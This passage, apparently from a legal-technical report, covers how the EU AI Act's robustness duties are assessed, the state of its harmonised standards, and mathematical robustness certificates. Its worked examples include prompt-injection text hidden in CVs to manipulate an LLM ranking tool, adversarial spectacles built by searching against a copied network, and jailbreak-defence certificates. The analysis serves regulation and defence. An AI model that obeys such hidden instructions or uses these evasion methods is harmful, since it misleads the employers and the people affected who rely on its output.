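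The original Article 43(3) brought the documentation and testing powers of Annex VII into the product procedures, but not its assessment of the quality management system. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have added that assessment but deleted the sentence containing the testing powers. They warned that where a manufacturer used module H, an assessor could then approve its organisation without having to test or inspect the AI system.

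The adopted text avoids that result. The new Article 43(3) keeps the points of Annex VII on examining documentation, ordering or running tests and obtaining model access, and adds the assessment of the quality management system and the surveillance that follows. This addresses the warning about the proposal and most of the objection to the original Act. The article appeared a week before the amendments, so it does not cover them.

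The outside body must examine the technical documentation, but it has to run its own tests only if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it. An uncritical assessor could therefore accept favourable test reports without ever attacking the system.

Some manufacturers need no outside assessor even though their product contains high-risk AI. Toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. The new Article 43(3) preserves such options only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the same provision, including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose an outside assessment.

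This answers a question of interpretation that Jacobs and colleagues raised. Read literally, the rule that ties high-risk status to compulsory third-party assessment would exclude any toy that can avoid such an assessment. They argued that the classification should disregard the exemption for harmonised standards, because otherwise the exemption's conditions in Article 43(3) would have no purpose. A recital in the amendments supports them by treating such products as high-risk while letting the manufacturer choose the procedure. The relevant points of Annex VII assign every step of the added quality-system assessment to a notified body, and the amended text does not explain who carries it out when no notified body is involved.

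Another gap concerns custom-made medical devices. Under the medical devices law, most of them need no third-party assessment, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Jacobs and colleagues cite custom-made software whose output informs a diagnosis or treatment where a mistake could kill. Because third-party assessment is not compulsory, the software is not high-risk under the product route, and Article 15's requirements on attacks do not apply through that route. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the July 2026 amendments do not contain one.

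Those amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Act's requirements will now apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation already requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. An industrial robot that uses such a component to stop its arm when a person comes near will therefore still go to an outside body.

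The powers of that body are less certain. The Commission must carry over the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but it is not required to carry over Article 43 or Annex VII. Module H is also available for these machines, so the concern about approving an organisation without testing its AI system could return unless the Commission or the assessors address it.

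### The AI Office as assessor

The 2026 amendments created a special arrangement for some systems that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose AI models, now also supervises most systems built on such a model if the same company or group developed both. It now supervises any system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine as well.

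If one of these systems is high-risk and requires a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing and testing it before sale. The provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can immediately withdraw the assignment for poor performance. Because the Commission assigns the work, providers presumably can no longer choose their assessor. That would weaken a common criticism of private assessment, that companies choose the body that judges them, although they would still pay it.

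Few systems are likely to take this route. Article 75's arrangement for companies that build both the model and the system excludes products under Annex I, which leaves mainly biometric systems. An emotion recognition service might qualify if its seller also developed the general-purpose model it uses. The stadium system does not qualify, because its network only recognises faces. The ranking tool would not qualify even if the language-model firm made it. The AI Office would then supervise the tool but would not assess it before sale, because employment systems need no third-party assessment.

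### Who can act as a notified body

To become a notified body, a certification company applies to the notifying authority of its member state, which checks its independence, staff and procedures, often on the basis of an accreditation certificate. The Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the company has no such certificate. A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and may not offer consultancy that conflicts with this role. A firm that helped the stadium vendor design its defences should therefore not certify them.

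Each designation covers only certain systems, identified by codes in a new Annex XIV for product laws, biometric uses and types of technology. The stadium vendor needs a body with the code for remote biometric identification and probably the code for image and video processing. None of the codes refers to cybersecurity or attack testing. Notified bodies must have staff who know the Act's requirements, including Article 15, but a vendor or buyer cannot tell from the codes whether a body employs anyone who has attacked a face-recognition system.

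Bodies already designated under product laws can start assessing AI in those products sooner if their existing designation covered independence and competence to the Act's standard. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear when this power to assess ends. Under the explanatory recital, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The article sets the application deadline but no end date for the power. If the recital's reading prevailed, a body whose application was still pending in August 2028 could not assess the AI in products it had certified for years.

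How quickly biometric vendors can get an assessment before December 2027 will depend on how many bodies are designated. The Commission must publish a current list of these bodies with their identification numbers and permitted activities. A vendor should check the list for bodies with the right codes, because many designated bodies cannot assess its system.

The capacity of notified bodies also affects systems that don't need one today. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to points 2 to 8 of Annex III without a new act of Parliament and Council. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough resources. The ranking tool could therefore later need an outside assessment, but a shortage of assessors would count against the change even if self-assessment worked badly.

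## Standards, cybersecurity schemes and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 sets no pass mark, so a provider that has assessed its own system cannot be sure that an authority will later agree with the result. The presumption of conformity reduces this uncertainty. If a system meets a recognised standard or scheme, authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard or scheme covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

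The Act recognises four routes to a presumption of conformity for resistance to attack: harmonised standards, common specifications, certificates under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. As of December 2026, a provider cannot yet rely on any of them for Article 15. Only one harmonised standard has the necessary legal status, and it covers quality management.

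### Trigger, reach and rebuttal

A harmonised standard gives the presumption only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, a step known as citation. Before that, conformity with the standard has no legal effect, as the Commission confirmed in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The system must also conform to the standard, but it does not need a certificate. The software company could test its ranking tool against a cited standard and claim the presumption itself. An outside laboratory's certificate would only be evidence that the tool conformed.

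Under Article 40(1), the presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the Act's requirements. An annex to each standard, usually lettered ZA, shows which clauses correspond to which articles. If the stadium vendor applies a standard that covers only Article 15(5), the presumption covers attacks but not heavy rain, which falls under Article 15(4). A provider can also apply only part of a standard, in which case the presumption is limited to that part.

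Authorities can overturn the presumption. Suppose an inspector finds that hidden instructions lift weak candidates onto the ranking tool's shortlist in 30 per cent of attempts. If the company skipped tests that the standard requires, the presumption never arose. If it followed the standard fully, the authority must show that the tool falls short of Article 15. If the authority then restricts the tool, Article 79 requires it to state whether the failure is due to shortcomings in the standard. Article 82 also allows an authority to order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

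The European Parliament or a member state can also challenge a standard itself by filing a formal objection, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A withdrawal would affect every provider that relied on the standard, regardless of how well its own product performed.

Standards remain voluntary. A provider that applies none of them can still comply with Article 15, but it has to demonstrate compliance entirely with its own evidence.

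### Where the standards stand

The Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the European standards bodies then draft the text, collect comments in a public enquiry, vote and publish. The Commission reviews the result before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

The standards for the AI Act have taken much longer than planned. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, how they fitted together, and their structure and scope.

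The table shows the standards that matter most for resistance to attack. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | State in December 2026 | Presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 | Yes, for quality management only |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, in enquiry since 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 | No |
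| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Under development | No |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026 | No |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard as the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's citation to 14 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC's draft for comment had clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. To conform, the software company would need a procedure for replacing its language model, but the new model could still follow every hidden instruction. The Commission had earlier ruled out using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to support the Act because its objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

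This citation raises a small legal question because Article 40(1) grants high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on such systems, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The July amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for both sections. The legislators evidently think that standards can cover both, so a challenge on this point seems unlikely to succeed. The same passage requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together.

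Risk management matters for attacks because the cybersecurity draft has no risk process of its own. It identifies AI-specific risks and refers them to the provider's overall process under Article 9, which prEN 18228 is meant to describe. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed prEN 18228 as under development in July.

The numbering of the EN 18229 series can mislead anyone who reads certificates. Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness, but the committee has since reorganised the series. Parts 1 to 3 now cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, puts robustness in a new Part 5. DIN still lists the draft of Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it describes a standard on transparency.

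The robustness part could well arrive too late. Part 2 became a project in September 2025, and DIN dates its draft January 2027, sixteen months later. At that pace, the robustness draft would appear in December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The committee may be faster this time because it had already worked on robustness under the old division.

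The outlook for cybersecurity is better. The draft standard, prEN 18282, entered its enquiry more than eight months late, but the Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven weeks after it was published. If prEN 18282 is published in January as scheduled and passes review as quickly, it would be cited around the end of March 2027. The stadium vendor would then have about eight months to apply it, but would still need a notified body if other standards were missing.

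### How the draft cybersecurity standard works

According to its table of contents, the draft standard from CEN and CENELEC has the provider work in sequence, determining the relevant circumstances, identifying vulnerabilities and threats, deciding which risks matter, selecting measures, testing them and documenting the result.

For the stadium system, the circumstances would include where the cameras hang, how staff use the matches and which assets need protection, such as the trained network and the database of offenders. A vulnerability might be that the network relies heavily on the area around the eyes. The threat is a banned supporter who practises with patterned spectacles at home. The risk combines the likelihood of such an attack with its harm, such as a violent offender going unrecognised or staff accusing somebody else. The vendor must then decide whether to accept or reduce that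 risk.

The draft sorts measures against each main attack type into the five kinds listed in Article 15(5). The vendor could prevent some evasion attacks by training the network on faces with patterned accessories, and detect others with a second program that looks for unusual patterns. It could respond by sending a suspicious image to a human examiner, and resolve the weakness by retraining the network. The draft defines the fifth kind, control, as limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time, by technical or organisational means. A rule that staff need further evidence before they act on a match would qualify, because it reduces the harm even when the spectacles fool the network.

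The draft is less developed for systems like the ranking tool. Its table of contents has separate headings for all five kinds of measure against evasion, but only one undivided clause on generative AI, including large language models. That clause begins on page 35 and the chapter on testing begins on page 36, which leaves about a page, very little for prompt injection, the most obvious danger to the software company's product. The draft's broad definition of evasion may also cover prompt injection, in which case the company could use the evasion measures too.

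Clause 11 deals with testing. One subclause covers "life cycle triggers", presumably the events that make a test necessary, such as a change of model. The part on adversarial testing covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design and run tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, which is part of the threat model. If the stadium vendor assumes that attackers know nothing about its network, it can leave out the supporter who has downloaded the public version. Separate subclauses cover poisoning, confidentiality attacks and "composite and red-team testing". In red-team testing, people play the attacker and look for any way to succeed, which can reveal combinations of weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss.

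### Who sets the pass mark

The last subclause on testing, 11.9, is called "Acceptance criteria". The free sample of the draft ends partway through the definitions, so it does not show whether the standard sets a threshold or leaves it to the provider.

The evidence suggests that the provider sets the threshold. Subclauses 11.7, 11.8 and 11.9 of the draft all begin on page 39, as does clause 12, so 11.9 can only be a few sentences long. That is hardly enough to set thresholds for every kind of high-risk system, and Article 9(8) of the Act already leaves thresholds to the provider. The draft's introduction also lets providers replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if they justify it in the technical documentation.

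According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution achieves its goal. The Commission will review the final text against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under that checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A clause that let every provider choose any threshold would probably fail that review or lead to a citation with restrictions.

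A standard could satisfy the checklist without specifying any numbers if it prescribed how to derive the threshold from the risk. Two laboratories would then agree on whether the ranking tool had met a limit of 2 per cent, but they could still disagree on whether that limit was right, and two competing providers might derive different limits. A buyer comparing products would therefore need to see each product's threshold as well as the statement that the product had met it.

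In its request, the Commission recognises that providers need a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues complained that the planned standards were too general to supply these options. The detailed treatment of evasion in prEN 18282 partly addresses that complaint, but the acceptance clause is brief, which suggests that their point about thresholds still holds.

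Even after citation, the standard would cover only part of Article 15(5), because the draft deals with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. If an attacker stole an administrator's password and edited the shortlist directly, conformity with EN 18282 would give the software company no presumption of conformity on that point.

The draft also leaves open how to treat a recruiter who uses his own login to favour a friend, because it contains both "unauthorized", from the article, and "malicious", from the recital.

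### A certificate that cites a draft

If a certification company tested the ranking tool this month and issued a "robustness certificate in accordance with prEN 18282", the tool would gain no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited the standard. According to a note on its cover, the draft also may not be referred to as a European Standard, so the software company could not honestly advertise its tool as certified to one.

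Buyers should expect to see such certificates anyway. An online catalogue that sells the CEN and CENELEC draft has a "Get Certified" prompt and sponsored entries for certification bodies. The same page lists the document as unpublished and "Not Harmonized".

The presumption of conformity would apply to systems that conform to the edition of the standard cited by the Commission. The committee can change anything in the draft after the enquiry, including the acceptance criteria, so the citation would not give the existing certificate any more legal effect. The software company would have to compare the draft with the cited edition and repeat any test whose requirements had changed.

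The test results behind such a certificate can still go into the technical documentation as evidence of compliance with Article 15, and an authority would then judge them on their merits. The same applies to tests under published international standards that the Commission has not cited, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. If a certificate cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness, the buyer should ask for the edition and date of the document that the testers used, because that number now belongs to a draft on transparency.

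### The Ombudsman's request for transparency

If the standard leaves the threshold to providers, it matters who wrote the standard, but the public cannot find out. The committee's internal platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's affiliation without consent.

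Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, so the public should know whose interests the drafters represent. It also claimed that large technology companies dominate the work.

The Commission replied that standards become part of EU law only once they are cited, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It pointed to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is a fair answer to the claim about numbers but not to the claim about influence, since a company that can pay an expert to attend every meeting may shape a text more than several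 volunteers who attend occasionally. Outsiders cannot check either claim while the experts' affiliations stay secret.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and they come late for prEN 18282, which was already at the enquiry stage in May.

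Since a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice, the Commission has accepted that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. A buyer can therefore request EN 18286 now, but must pay to read the cybersecurity draft until the Commission cites the final version.

### Common specifications and guidance

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A system that follows these specifications gains the same kind of presumption, again only for the requirements they cover. They are less voluntary than standards because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

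The missed deadlines seem to satisfy part of this test. However, under a recital reproduced from the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), the Commission should consider whether a delay results from the technical complexity of the standard before it turns to common specifications. Technical complexity could plausibly explain a delay in standards for attack testing. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

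In the meantime it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance may be useful to a provider, but following it creates no presumption of conformity. This applies to the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which describes itself as not legally binding. The guide also points readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness, but that number now covers a different subject.

### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

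The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets the EU create certification schemes for digital products, services and processes. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under such a scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them, provided that the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. A statement of conformity under the scheme has the same effect. Where the scheme allows it, the manufacturer can issue this statement itself, so even this route does not always involve an outside assessor.

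There seems to be no EU cybersecurity scheme for AI systems yet. The first scheme, EUCC, covers ICT products such as chips and smart cards. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method under which evaluators test a product against a document listing the threats it must resist and the protections it offers. The stadium vendor might buy a camera with a certified security chip, but the stadium could learn nothing from that certificate about resistance to patterned spectacles unless the document listed adversarial examples among the threats.

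A future AI cybersecurity scheme could be valuable if it specified attacks and thresholds. It would still not let the stadium vendor avoid a notified body, because Article 43 makes the choice of assessment procedure depend on standards and common specifications and does not mention cybersecurity certificates.

### A secure product with a model that is easy to fool

The newest route is Article 42(3), added by the July 2026 amendments for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Such a system is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The new paragraph largely repeats a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act.

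The presumption of conformity depends on three conditions. The product must meet the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet that Act's requirements for such procedures. In its declaration of conformity under the same Act, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

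Suppose the stadium vendor has very good conventional security. The system encrypts its footage, has no default passwords and installs signed updates, and the vendor fixes reported software bugs within days. But anyone can defeat the system's face recognition with printed spectacles. A vendor that looked only at the first two conditions might conclude that Article 42(3) covers it.

The third condition prevents this. A system that spectacles can reliably defeat has probably not reached the level that Article 15 requires, so the vendor cannot truthfully demonstrate that it has. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading, since it calls for the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Evidence of good conventional security is useful for the part of Article 15(5) that prEN 18282 leaves out, but it cannot replace evidence about the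 model.

The manufacturer itself writes the document that contains the demonstration. Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act generally keeps the AI Act's assessment procedure for these products, so a notified body could question the stadium vendor's claim. A company under internal control faces no such check before sale and might simply state in its declaration that it has reached the required level. An authority would then have to ask for the test results behind the statement.

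The wording could also cause disputes, because Article 42(2) uses "presumed", which allows contrary evidence, whereas Article 42(3) uses "deemed", which lawyers often read as conclusive. A vendor would gain little by arguing that "deemed" stops authorities from reopening the question once it has fulfilled the conditions. An authority can still examine whether the third condition was met, and that means examining how the system performs under attack. The difference in wording may not be deliberate, since the Commission also used "deemed" to describe the ordinary presumption in its reply to the Ombudsman.

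Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves the requirements on accuracy and robustness untouched, so the vendor must prove separately that the system works in rain and poor light. Some providers cannot use this route at all, because the Act covers products and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not stand-alone online services. If employers reach the ranking tool only through a web browser, the software company may fall outside the Act and have to wait for the cybersecurity standard. The Act also excludes medical devices covered by the EU's medical device laws.

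Under its original timetable, the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III systems.

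## Mathematical certificates: what a proof of robustness covers

As long as no standard gives a presumption of conformity for resistance to attack, a provider must rely on its own evidence. The strictest kind is a mathematical certificate. Its value to a buyer depends on which input changes it covers and whether real attackers use only those changes.

### Local robustness and certified accuracy

Most proofs cover one input at a time. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius r, if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

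The result depends on how one measures distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the input. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker brightens 100 colour values in an image by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 1.

The certified radius of an input is the largest radius for which a method has proved local robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the method proves robust at a stated radius. Suppose the stadium vendor tests 1,000 labelled faces. The network identifies 900 correctly, and the proof succeeds for 650 of those and for 40 of the 100 wrong answers. Certified accuracy is 65 per cent, because the 40 proofs of wrong answers do not count. The other 250 correct answers may or may not be vulnerable, since a method can fail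 to prove robustness even where it exists.

### Exact verification and bound propagation

Exact verification searches for a counterexample. The verifier converts every calculation in the network into a mathematical constraint, adds the limits on permitted changes to the input, and runs a solver program to determine whether any input within those limits gets a different label. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists.

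This search can take an extremely long time. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and the solver may have to consider both cases for each unit. With 300 undecided units, there are 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) point out in *Towards Robust LLMs* that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Bound propagation is faster because it calculates with ranges instead of searching through cases. For example, a toy network has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes their difference and their sum, subtracts the difference from the sum, and reports a match if the result is above 0.25. The inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.2 to 0.4, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.4 and the sum between 0.6 and 1.0. Subtracting these ranges gives a result between 0.2 and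 1.0. Since 0.2 is below the threshold, the proof fails.

In fact the result can never fall below 0.4, because it always equals twice the second input. The method missed this because it treated the sum and the difference as if they could vary independently. Verifiers reduce such errors by splitting the problem, a technique called branch and bound. The same arithmetic gives a result of at least 0.3 whether the first input is between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.6. This minimum is above the threshold in both halves, so the proof succeeds.

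The winning tool in this year's international competition for verifiers combines these two techniques and runs them on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test problems, one of which uses an image network with 138 million parameters and permits changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The proposers of one problem cut two image transformers down to two and three layers, which left them classifying only about 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The permitted change was one brightness step out of 255. The language model behind the ranking tool is far larger than any network in the competition.

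The software that produces the proofs can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that a test suite called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Rounding is another problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while a deployed network rounds its numbers. Under earlier competition rules, if one tool proved a property and another submitted a counterexample valid only within the rounding tolerance, both could in principle count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report stricter rules for 2026 but concede that borderline cases remain.

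The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties, according to the catalogue entry for its European adoption, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The scope given there mentions no minimum radius or certified accuracy, so a vendor could presumably follow the standard carefully and prove robustness only against changes too small to matter. The last stage recorded in the entry is the close of a review in January 2023.

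Some researchers avoid most of this computation by designing the network so that its output cannot change quickly. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. If the network decides between two classes by the sign of a score, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by K. A score of 0.5 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.5. But the constants of successive layers multiply, so with ten layers at 1.5 each, K can be as high as about 58, and the certified radius for the same score falls below 0.01. Designers therefore try to keep each layer's constant at 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that running such a network once is enough to produce a certificate.

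### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with an ordinary classifier of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the majority reaches. The answer stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

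R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most frequent answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. This is the largest radius that can be proved from these probabilities alone.

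Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. A first batch of noisy copies, typically 100, identifies the likely winner. A second, much larger batch gives a cautious lower limit for pA, and the procedure assumes all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.89, and the radius falls to about 0.61. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The proof for each image therefore has a small, stated chance of error.

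The proof applies to the vote, not to the underlying classifier. If the stadium vendor certifies the smoothed version but ships the plain network because it is faster, the certificate does not cover the shipped product. The vote can also abstain. In a test by Cohen and colleagues, it abstained on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 copies of each and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000. They note that an attacker could force abstentions with changes inside the certified radius. A banned supporter could use this to keep the system from naming him.

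A radius of 0.64 is small for a face image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, each ranging from 0 to 255. Within that radius, the attacker could change one value by 163 steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. A pair of patterned spectacles that covered 3,000 pixels, or 6 per cent of the image, and changed each colour value there by 100 steps would produce an L2 distance of about 37, nearly 60 times the certified radius.

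### Current results on images

The table shows results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use smoothing, then remove most of the noise with an image-generation model before classification. They trained the classifier on the images this step distorted most. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of one and two billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

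| Work | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% | 67% | Statistical |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 37% | 57% | Statistical |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 79% | Statistical |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1.0 | 64% | 79% | Statistical |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3.0 | 29% | 68% | Statistical |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Deterministic |
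| Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Deterministic |

There has been considerable progress since 2019, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so sampling error alone could move their 64 per cent by about nine points either way. Proofs without any statistical error still mean sacrificing a lot of accuracy, and at radius 1.0 the network of Hu and colleagues misclassifies most unaltered pictures. Even a radius of 3.0 covers less than a tenth of the distance in the spectacles example.

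### Certificates for language models

A small change is harder to define in text, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have mostly adapted smoothing to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, using random edits instead of noise.

SmoothLLM, an early example, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the proof, which assumes that the attacker's text is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. This assumption is plausible for the gibberish strings that some automated attacks produce. It is less plausible for plain-language instructions, because a model can still read "rank this candidate first" with two or three typing errors in it.

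*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds in practice. In tests with two known attack methods, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack fails with at least a stated probability after k changes. This is more realistic, but the probability is measured on known attacks. A new attack may be less fragile, so the certificate loses part of the supposed advantage of proofs over tests.

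*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of input elements. The method leaves the fixed instructions intact, removes random parts of the user's text, and bases the result on many such runs. On the language model Llama-3, it reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests.

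A hypothetical case shows the limit of counting changes. Suppose a system reads a random 25 words of a 500-word CV in each run. If an applicant has replaced 10 words, about 60 per cent of the runs contain none of them, which may be enough to protect the majority result. If she has replaced 50, only about 7 per cent of the runs contain none. A hidden paragraph can easily contain 50 words, and a recruiter would probably not want a tool that reads only a twentieth of a CV at a time. The certificates also concern refusals of harmful requests, whereas a request to rank a candidate first is harmless in itself. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) covers whole conversations, but the property it aims to protect is also the model's safety.

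### Statistical certificates and attackers who search

A simpler kind of certificate puts an upper limit on how often a system fails under random conditions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and it works for any system as long as the trials resemble the conditions of use.

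Attackers search for inputs that fool a system instead of picking them at random. Suppose the pattern on a spectacle frame has 100 cells, each black or white, and that a billion of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns fool the stadium system. A random pattern then succeeds less than once in 10^20 tries, so 3,000 random trials will almost certainly find no failure. The bound of 0.1 per cent is correct, but a supporter with a copy of the network can change a few cells, check whether the match score falls, keep the change if it does, and repeat. If he finds one of the billion patterns this way, the spectacles may work every time he wears them.

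Smoothing also relies on random samples, but it protects against an attacker who searches because a theorem links the model's answers on noisy copies to every possible change within the radius. Without such a theorem, counting failures on random samples puts no limit on the failures an attacker could cause deliberately.

### RoMA and its claim to serve regulators

The RoMA framework shows how easily robustness to adversarial inputs can be confused with robustness to random changes. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) introduced it as a way to measure robustness against "adversarial inputs", but it calculates the probability that a random change causes a misclassification. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) presented it as the missing instrument of AI regulation and cited Article 15 among the duties it would help to meet.

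RoMA makes many random changes to an input and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they do not. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would cross a chosen limit. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category and adds a margin of error.

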